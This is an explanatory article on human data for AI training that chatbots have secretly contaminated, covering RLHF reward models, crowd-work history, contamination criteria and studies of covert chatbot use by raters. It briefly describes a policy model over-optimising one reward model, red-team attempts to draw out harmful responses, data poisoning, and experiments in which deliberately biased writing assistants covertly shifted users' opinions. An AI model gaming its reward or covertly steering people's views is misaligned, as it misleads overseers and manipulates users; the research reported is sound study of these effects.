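# Model-contaminated human data in AI feedback training and evaluation

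## What AI developers use human data for

Model-contaminated human data is data that an AI developer collects as human judgement although part of it came from a language model, and the developer either does not know this or cannot correct for it. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models offered for conversation. Developers pay people to say which of two answers is better, to try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and to supply the correct answers and human scores that test results are compared with. They also occasionally ask members of the public how AI should behave. Many of the people doing this work now use chatbots for it, and how much harm that does depends on what they were asked to supply.

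A rater is a person whom a developer pays to label, compare or write data for training or testing a model. For years developers found raters on crowd-work platforms, websites where employers post small tasks and strangers complete them for a fee. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it for full-time work, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that employers, or "requesters", posted surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training for approved workers, and that more than 500,000 people once had accounts. Requesters paid by the task, which rewarded speed. A task typically paid a few cents, according to a news report quoted by the data-visualisation site FlowingData. The requester then had up to 30 days to decide whether to accept the work and pay for it, according to Mechanical Turk's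 help page.

### From a rater's click to a trained model

After its initial training, on text alone, a language model only continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows this with a Llama model at that stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model toward answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from human comparisons. Developers first fine-tune the language model on example answers so that it responds to questions at all. Then they collect the comparisons, build the reward model, and finally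 train the language model using the reward model's scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters compared responses at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A rater typed a message, such as a request for help with a letter, and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. The conversation continued from there, with about four such choices per conversation. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic discarded the choices with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so each remaining record, called a preference label, shows only which response the rater preferred.

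The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a given prompt and answer. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects these numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1/(1 + 0.22) is about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will choose A about 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 in 100. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the gap.

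Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. It is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and about 1.70 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to shrink the penalty, which widens the gap between the scores when the rater picked A and narrows it when the rater picked B. The unexpected label, B, pushes on the gap about four and a half times as hard as A does (0.82 against 0.18). Because the formula has no term for who made the choice, a label that a rater copied from a chatbot moves the scores exactly as far as the same label from a rater who thought about it for ten minutes.

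In the last step, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. No rater looks at these answers one by one, so a quirk in the labels can affect many of them. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their labels in half and building a reward model on each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two reward models' scores broadly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that the scores diverged, with the reward model used in training scoring the answers higher, which means the language model had begun to satisfy peculiarities of one half of the labels. This test would not have revealed a peculiarity common to both halves.

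Developers ask people for these labels because it is hard to write down what makes an answer good. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for judgements that people make easily by intuition but would struggle to turn into rules for a program. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Anthropic's early assistant also relied heavily on crowd workers. Its datasets held about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 of them about helpfulness and 44,000 from attempts to provoke harmful responses. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data, and workers on Upwork supplied most of the rest. At one early stage, about 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data collected so far. The researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose which workers to keep by reading how sophisticated and varied their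 side of the conversation was, on the guess that people who write well also judge well. When they later compared labels on about 320 samples, Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reward model agreed best with the crowd workers, whose choices it was trained to predict. Selecting raters by their writing was a reasonable shortcut in 2022, but it would work poorly now because a chatbot can do the writing for them.

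### Three other uses

A red-team input is a prompt that someone writes to find out whether a model will behave badly. Anthropic's workers tried to draw out toxic language or get help with tasks such as planning a bank robbery. At each turn they chose the *more* harmful of the model's two responses, so that the conversation kept getting worse. Developers use people for this work to bring in intentions and tricks from outside the system, including ones that neither the developer nor the model would have come up with.

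Developers need people to provide gold labels and human baselines for testing. A gold label is a human label that testers treat as the correct answer when they score a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, call such human labels key to understanding what language models can do and whether their results are valid. If the labels came from a model, the score would partly measure how much models agree with each other. A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, so a model cannot stand in for them. Testers use the baseline to interpret a model's score. For example, Anthropic's reward model picked the better answer in 86% of the comparisons in one test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75%. Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowd workers preferred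 the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, though the researchers advised caution about this result.

Public input is the smallest of these uses by volume. Some developers train models using a written list of principles, which somebody has to choose. Lambert mentions that Anthropic has experimented with having outside groups draw up principles, which the company then used in training. Members of the public contribute their own views to this process, and they would not have had a say if a model had predicted those views instead, even accurately.

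### What has changed by 2026

When developers first made RLHF work, human data was the only viable kind. In 2022, Anthropic published an alternative called Constitutional AI, in which the developer shows a model two answers and a principle from a written list, asks which answer is better by that principle, and records the reply as a preference label. Labels that a developer knowingly takes from a model in this way are called AI feedback. They became common once models of the GPT-4 generation could judge text reliably, and their low price helped. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

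Developers who still pay a hundred times as much for a human label as for an AI label expect some advantage from it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. People make many scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a large dataset. A model makes the same mistakes each time, so buying more of its labels does not help. Human labels are therefore worth the higher price only if the errors in them are made by humans rather than by a model.

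For some tasks, developers don't need a human or an AI to judge each answer. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Most professional work can't be checked this way, because no program can establish that a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. For this work, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. A model grades each answer against the rubric. One rubric in Lambert's book, for a question about museum exhibits, begins by requiring exactly five artifacts.

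Models write some of these rubrics and hired professionals write others. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed what they wrote. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through the company each week.

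Some human data work now pays far more than a few cents a task. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more for lawyers, bankers, coders and journalists, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, with about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Roughly two-thirds of that revenue goes to the contractors. Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close on 30 September 2026, which TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* interprets as a sign that human data work has moved to specialised companies. Mercor's growth is consistent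 with that interpretation, but revenue doesn't measure how much data people produce. Money spent on an attorney's time buys far fewer labels than the same amount once bought on Mechanical Turk, so spending on people can rise while their share of the data falls.

How much AI developers still rely on people varies by task. Lambert judges that model-written text has largely replaced human writing for example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still write many of the prompts. Academic studies find AI feedback about as good as human feedback for preference labels, but the leading companies still buy human labels and regard them as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI preference data used in the latest models. In testing, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct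 answers. The human share may shrink further, since some researchers expect simulated software environments, where a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in some settings. In July 2026, Mercor itself bought a start-up that builds these environments.

### The third "artificial"

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence". A requester's software sent off a task and got an answer back as if from an AI system, but a person had done the work.

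In their 2023 paper "Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence", Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL estimated that a third or more of the workers on one Mechanical Turk writing task had used a language model. They pointed out that a requester who receives a model's answer through a worker loses the human standard they paid for, and could have prompted the model directly, probably for less money.

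## When human data counts as contaminated by a model

Human data counts as contaminated by a model when its use depends on human judgement, a model supplied part of the content, and whoever uses the data either does not know this or cannot correct for it.

The first condition is needed because the same data can be contaminated for one use and good for another. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) recruited 720 workers through the website Prolific to summarise medical abstracts, then ran a classifier over the summaries. Those the classifier attributed to a language model kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. A health website that just wanted good summaries would have done better with the workers who used a chatbot. But the researchers had borrowed the task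 from an experiment on how information gets lost as people retell it to one another, and a model-written summary is worthless for that experiment however many keywords it keeps.

The second condition is about where the content came from, not what it resembles. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared models with 588 people on Prolific, who each wrote the moral of a story. The researchers removed morals that a model had probably written, since otherwise they would have been comparing models partly with themselves. They acknowledged that this could tilt the dataset toward morals unlike a model's. Some people write bland, generic morals without help. Those morals are human data, and deleting them makes people look more different from models than they are.

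If the third condition fails, the developer has a mixed dataset but isn't misled by it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed model-written responses in their own crowdsourced data. About a quarter of those 44 kept the responses and labelled them, and a quarter analysed them separately. Permitted assistance (model help that the data collector chose, allowed and recorded) isn't contamination either, because it doesn't mislead the developer.

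Knowing that a dataset contains model output is often not enough to correct for it. Write p for the contamination rate, the share of items whose content came from a model. If a share h of people's own labels favour longer answers, and a share m of the model's labels do, the developer observes

o = (1 − p) × h + p × m

and can recover the human share as h = (o − p × m) / (1 − p). Suppose 60% of the labels favour the longer answer, 30% of the labels came from a chatbot, and the chatbot picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Then h is (0.60 − 0.24) / 0.70, or about 51%, so people hardly cared about length. If p were really 15%, h would be about 56%. The correction therefore needs a good estimate of p, and it also assumes that the raters who used a chatbot would otherwise have answered like the rest. Even then it repairs only an average. A reward model learns from individual labels, and nothing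 in the formula identifies the ones to throw out.

The third condition also means that the same data can be contaminated for one user but not for another. A data vendor might let its workers use a chatbot, record every instance, and then sell the results to a developer as human judgement. The data is then contaminated for the developer but not for the vendor, which has a record of where the chatbot was used.

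### Neighbouring problems

Model contamination can reverse a measured preference, whereas random label noise tends to weaken it. Suppose raters working unaided would choose answer A over answer B 82% of the time. If 40% of the labels are random clicks, A's share falls to 69%, so A still ranks first. If 40% are copied from a chatbot that always picks B, A's share falls to 49% and B ranks first. The copied labels introduce systematic bias, which is error in a consistent direction that does not average out. Careless answering usually produces noise, although a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer also introduces bias. A developer can cancel that bias by shuffling the order of the answers, but shuffling does not remove a chatbot's bias toward particular answers.

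The usual checks for carelessness can also miss raters who use a chatbot. A requester who has no correct answers often compares raters with each other, which exposes random clickers because they agree with other people only by chance. Raters who copy from the same chatbot agree with each other closely, so they can pass this check. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, therefore score a rater only on agreement with others that the chatbot's answers do not explain.

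A saboteur wants the data to be bad, and a data poisoner plants examples chosen to give the trained model a particular fault. The ordinary covert user, who doesn't disclose the model's help, just wants to finish the task, and the direction of the error depends on which chatbot they used. These categories can overlap. Zhang and colleagues consider a rater who works out an honest answer, looks up the chatbot's, and reports "yes" if either one is yes. They regard this as closer to malice than to laziness, and the resulting labels would meet all three conditions for contamination.

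AI feedback can consist of exactly the same labels as contaminated data, but the developer asked for them and knows which model produced them.

"Data contamination" also has an older meaning in AI research. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of speech recognition, uses it for models that have been trained on test material, which can inflate their scores. Model-contaminated human data is a different problem, in which a model's output has leaked into the human data. A benchmark can have both problems if the model under test was trained on the questions and a chatbot wrote the "human" answers.

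The closest published term is "LLM Pollution", from *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025). The term covers participants who use a model for part of a study and participants who have an AI agent complete all of it. It also covers people who behave differently because they suspect that a model is involved or because they have used one before. This last group falls outside the definition above, since no model supplied any of the content.

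### Three roles for a rater's judgement

The first condition requires the use to depend on human judgement, which it can do in more than one way. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater's judgement can have in training a model.

In the first, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers on cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and chose raters partly for agreement with their own labels. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they can overrule the rater.

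In the second role, raters supply evidence that the designers do not have. This may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early assistant in this category because its crowd workers applied their own standards.

In the third role, authority, a judgement counts because of who made it, whether or not it matches some independent truth. Coyne doesn't think a lone crowd worker has any authority over a developer, but a randomly chosen or representative group might, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Coyne recommends this role for politically contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election.

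Coyne discusses how developers should design data collection, which is a separate question from covert chatbot use. Each role still suggests a conclusion about such use, though all of these conclusions need some qualification. Under extension, a label copied from a chatbot looks harmless, because the designers only want their own view applied and it shouldn't matter what applies it. Under evidence, copying removes the label's independence. Under authority, copying defeats the purpose of collecting the label.

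Under extension, copying a chatbot's answers is harmless if the chatbot agrees with the designers on the cases they hired raters to judge. The designers can check agreement only on cases they have already judged themselves, and a high score on those is weak evidence about the rest. A rater's chatbot probably hasn't been given the full instructions, and it had no access to the chat room where the researchers settled the edge cases. It may also be a competitor's product, trained to that company's preferences. Coyne thinks extension suits matters of style, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in its own product's tone. But raters who consult a competitor's chatbot about style would be extending the competitor's taste.

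When raters answer questions of fact, losing their independence does not always make the labels less accurate. Suppose five raters each judge correctly 70% of the time, independently of each other. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If three of the five instead copy from one chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, the majority answer is always the chatbot's, and accuracy falls to 70%. But if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, copying raises accuracy to 90%. For many technical questions in 2026, the chatbot may well be more accurate than the raters.

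In every case, the developer loses a sound basis for confidence in the labels. When five independent raters of this kind all agree on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, they are right about 99% of the time. Five copies of the chatbot's answer are right only as often as the chatbot is, but in the dataset they look the same as five independent answers that agree. If the developer was paying people to catch that chatbot's mistakes, the labels don't help even if they are 90% accurate, because they repeat those mistakes.

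When ratings are meant to show what a community thinks, Coyne notes that a rater can help either by being good at judging what the community thinks or by being one member of a representative sample. A chatbot could conceivably be a good judge, but it can't be a member of the sample, so each copied answer replaces one person's view with a guess about people in general. Coyne warns against using agreement between raters as a quality check here, since a divided community should produce divided labels. Copying would increase agreement, and a developer who ignored this warning might mistake the increase for an improvement.

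The authority verdict is the strongest of the three, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Even a perfect prediction of what a representative would have said is not that representative's decision, just as a jury verdict would not stand if a juror had sent a well-informed substitute. But people with authority often take advice, and a member of a citizens' panel who adopts a chatbot's recommendation after thinking about it has still decided. Authority is lost when the person makes no decision, and model-written text is only a sign that this may have happened. The verdict also doesn't apply to most paid raters, who on Coyne's account have no such authority.

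A developer can't tell how much damage copying did without first deciding what role its raters have. Coyne finds that confusion about this role is common. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but weren't told clearly whose standard to apply. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities and choosing a role for each. That would also help with contamination, because a developer could then tolerate some copying in labels about tone but treat it as a serious fault in labels about facts.

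### Five hard cases

Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with the help of a spellchecker is "synthetic". A traditional spellchecker that fixes "recieve" adds nothing that users of the data are likely to want to measure, but a language model asked to correct grammar can change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments. Some of the instructions asked for grammar corrections only. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. After a grammar edit, the sentence made the opposite claim, that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready. The models' revisions changed the essays' meaning more than the students'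 own revisions did, and tended to shift it in the same direction, while the students' changes varied in direction.

These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more careful. But the result bears on a common view among researchers that it is fine to use a model for editing or grammar polishing. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 18% of those who gave an opinion named this as an acceptable use, more than named any other kind of help with a task. Using a model to fix spelling seems reasonable, but letting it rewrite sentences seems risky, at least when someone will later treat them as the writer's opinion.

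Rilla and colleagues also count machine translation as a form of pollution, although they describe it as one of the innocent ones. A rater who machine-translates only the instructions, reads two answers in the original and picks one has supplied the whole label. If the rater also translates the answers and then judges which is more polite, the translation model has rewritten the wording being judged, and the developer should count the label as contaminated. If the label is instead about which answer gave the right train time, the translation probably doesn't affect it.

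A rater who asks a chatbot to explain a technical answer and then decides alone is harder to classify, because some of the grounds for the decision come from a model. This seems fine under extension and authority, just as a juror may listen to an expert witness. Under evidence, it depends on what the chatbot explained. If it gave background on how a drug works, the rater still has to compare the two answers. But an explanation of why answer A is wrong makes most of the judgment for the rater, and every other rater who asks the same chatbot will probably get the same explanation.

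Some evidence suggests that consulting a model contaminates people's writing less than letting it write for them. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Those who used it only lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of the control group. Among heavy users, the proportion of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the control group. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the light users may have been people with firmer opinions. Seeing an AI's judgement can also change a person's own. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants reversed about a third of their judgements of faces when an AI disagreed.

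Banning chatbots wouldn't fully remove this case, because search engines now put model-written summaries above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock results pages about debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than did those who saw none.

A rater might make a decision and then let a chatbot write the reasons. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, list their reasons, and write a paragraph. A chatbot then wrote its own paragraph from just one of these three. The writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only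 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones the chatbot had written, and judged the writers on many qualities. With AI help, writers came across as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and much more informative (23.4).

The distortion was larger when the chatbot had less information from the person. Averaged over 20 qualities, it was 10.5 points when the chatbot saw only the rating and 4.8 when it rewrote the person's full paragraph. The larger figure is the relevant one for a rater who clicks on an answer and then has a chatbot justify the choice.

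So the rater's explanation is contaminated, but the label is not. This doesn't affect a developer who trains a reward model on the labels alone. A developer who trains a model on the explanations, or reads them to find out which raters think carefully, is working with the chatbot's reasoning. The rater's approval doesn't remove the contamination. Writers in the experiment preferred the chatbot's paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and about half of those said it reflected their opinion better. Yet most writers also said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme. On the authority view, there is a fair case that text someone has read and approved is theirs, but it is still off by several points as evidence of what they thought beforehand.

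Heavy chatbot use made essays more neutral in the happiness study but made opinions more extreme in the British study. This is probably because the chatbots in the British study always received the writer's position and argued for it, while many heavy users in the happiness study let the chatbot answer an open question. If so, the direction of the bias depends on both which model raters use and how they use it.

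### Opinions that earlier chatbot use has shaped

In the last case, the rater answers without a model but formed the opinion partly by using one. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested continuations whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

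Independent judges then labelled each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, since people who rushed were more affected, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. In a survey afterwards, with no assistant present, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few participants noticed anything odd about the assistant, and even among those who disagreed with it, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

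A follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, addressed one weakness of the earlier work, which had not recorded participants' opinions before they started writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with an assistant biased in favour of it. Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing, and their attitudes moved less, so the arguments alone do not explain the effect.

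The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

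These effects are large for a few minutes of typing, but the researchers built the assistants to be one-sided. Everyday chatbots are usually less one-sided, though people use them far more. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the change lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use.

An opinion formed in this way should not count as contaminated. No model supplied any of the content of the answer, and people have always taken their opinions partly from newspapers, teachers and friends. If past influence were enough, nearly all human data would soon count as contaminated, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of human data from another. For a developer who wants to know what the public thinks, or who has given a panel of citizens some authority, opinions that chatbots have helped to form are the right data, because people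 now hold those opinions. However, if the assistant is active in the box where the person types the answer, a model may be supplying part of the content, and the ordinary conditions apply.

Human labels may not give a developer evidence that is independent of models. If thousands of raters have picked up the same leaning from the same few chatbots, their labels will share it, even if every rater answered honestly and alone. Rules against chatbot use and software that detects it can't help with this, because the raters aren't using chatbots during the task.

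## How often people hand their tasks to chatbots

The best measurements of covert chatbot use come from the summer of 2023 and cover only one task, writing short summaries on crowd-work platforms. About a third of the workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. The evidence about people who now rate answers for AI developers is mostly leaked documents, confessions and firings, which show that some of them use chatbots but not how common this is.

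### Two experiments from 2023

Around 1 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to about 100 words. They estimated the pay at $15 an hour. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

To estimate how many of the 46 new summaries a model had written, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that outputs the probability that a text is model-written. Its training examples were summaries that workers had produced for the same task before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. With a cutoff of 50% probability, the classifier labeled 21 of the new summaries (46%) as model-written. With a cutoff of 98%, it labeled 15 (33%). The published range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff.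 The small sample adds more uncertainty than the cutoff does, with 95% confidence intervals of 31 to 61% at the 50% cutoff and 20 to 45% at the 98% cutoff.

The classifier's results agreed fairly well with the workers' keystrokes, which the researchers had logged but the classifier never saw. Five workers typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and at the strict cutoff the classifier counted all five as human. Thirteen summaries contained pasted text but shared less than a tenth of their wording with the abstract, as one would expect if the text came from a chatbot. The classifier attributed ten of those to a model.

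The choice of task is a bigger problem. The researchers picked summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, and workers could paste the instructions into the chatbot. They wrote that it was unclear whether the result would carry over to tasks less suited to ChatGPT. The rate they found was probably near the highest in crowd work at the time.

In July 2023 the EPFL group and collaborators repeated the exercise on Prolific with 168 workers (161 in the version published in 2025, with the same percentages). Veselovsky and colleagues gave these workers no instructions about chatbots and estimated that 33 to 35% had used one, depending on the method for converting the classifier's probabilities into a count. Prolific workers pasted text much less often than the Mechanical Turk workers had (53% against 89%), but the two estimates were close. This agreement between groups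 with different habits supports "about a third" better than either sample alone.

Three weeks later, the same team ran the 720-worker Prolific experiment mentioned earlier, randomly assigning people to nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a model. When the researchers directly asked workers not to and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying, the estimate fell to 15.9%.

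With the request alone, the estimate was 24.0%, down from 27.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The request had a much larger effect on what people admitted. In a questionnaire afterwards, 15.8% of the unrestricted workers said they had used ChatGPT for the task, compared with only 3.0% of those who had received the direct request and faced no other obstacle. It seems that many of them still used ChatGPT but didn't admit it. Across all nine versions, 31 workers met strict criteria for chatbot use, such as finishing implausibly fast or pasting in fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

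This is awkward for AI developers, because a company that forbids chatbots cannot find out how well the rule works by asking its raters.

### Newer figures

More recent figures are self-reported. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang paper on corrupted crowdsourcing data discussed earlier) in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. This is close to the 2023 estimates, but it measures the share of people who use models, not the share of answers written with them. Someone who uses a chatbot on one survey in ten might say yes, so the share of answers could be lower than 34%. But the 2023 workers clearly under-reported their use, and if people still do, the true share of users is above 34%.

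Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had used crowdsourcing to collect free text, 44 had noticed model-written responses. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem at least once and don't measure how many responses were affected in any one dataset. They could be too high, because researchers worried about chatbots were more likely to answer the survey, or too low, because those who never looked for model-written text had little chance of seeing it.

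Most of the 44 based their suspicions on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast completion, while only five had used detection software. Nine had firmer evidence because workers had told them. Six of the 44 kept the suspected responses in their data and treated them like any others.

Nine of the survey's 155 respondents (5.8%) said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it. The researchers had not asked respondents to avoid AI. This happened even though the respondents were mostly academics writing about their own professional experience, with no obvious reason to rush.

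Repeating the 2023 experiments would be harder now. The classifier worked because it had to learn only one task and, in practice, recognise only one chatbot. Even then, general-purpose detectors did worse. When the EPFL researchers gave ten ChatGPT summaries to GPTZero, a commercial detector, it identified six. Workers can now choose from many chatbots and ask them to avoid the usual mannerisms. A classifier would miss some of that text, so its count would tend to be too low.

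Most of these figures also count people, whereas a developer needs the contamination rate p, the share of items that are contaminated. The two are nearly equal in the Mechanical Turk study because almost everyone wrote one summary, but they can differ widely in commercial work. When about 20 workers produce 80% of a dataset, as at one stage of Anthropic's early data collection, p depends mostly on how much those 20 use chatbots. The two also differ when chatbot users work faster. Veselovsky and colleagues report that in the 720-person experiment, workers who admitted using a model took 21.9% less time than the others. Suppose a third of raters use a chatbot, save that much time on each item, and work the same hours as everyone else. Each of them completes about 1.28 items for every one an unaided rater completes, so p is 39% instead of 33%.

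### Dismissals at the companies that supply AI developers

The most detailed account of AI use among people training a leading developer's models is Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI's models, two of them through Mercor. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI for "a little boost" showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

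One of the documents instructs contractors who review other contractors' work. The reviewers must not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation, or rely on AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. They should judge the overall pattern of someone's work, watching for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. They must never explain what made them suspicious, since that would teach people how to hide their AI use. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one on a task.

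None of this shows what share of contractors used AI. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so "tons" might mean a hundred people (1%) or a thousand (10%). Even an exact count of dismissals would depend on both how many people used AI and how good reviewers were at noticing it, so a rise in dismissals could come from either.

Some of the people dismissed may also have done nothing wrong. Workers at Outlier, a platform owned by the data supplier Scale AI, said they could be accused of cheating with AI if their writing was "too good for a human being". They were speaking to the Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes data workers' accounts of their jobs. Suppliers will make such mistakes if they hire people for their polished writing and then treat polish as a sign of cheating.

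Scale AI had the problem much earlier. Its "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents reported by the magazine *Inc.* and relayed by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of the spammers still got paid. If "thought processes" means written-out reasoning for a model to learn from, Google was paying for experts to write this text.

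In July 2026, Benja (2026) summarised a *New Scientist* investigation in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (roughly, "People hired to train AI admit they are using AI"). The investigation found that many paid AI trainers use chatbots for their tasks against company rules, but the summary again gives no figure beyond "many". Infrapink and other users of a discussion forum posted excerpts from interviews with workers, without naming the source. One worker, referred to as Alice, felt no guilt about using chatbots and said that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. Another, Bob, had secretly used AI on training tasks at Outlier before the platform promoted him to a job that included catching others who did. He searched screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals, which would not have shown a chatbot open on a phone.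 He said management wavered between light tolerance and outright bans.

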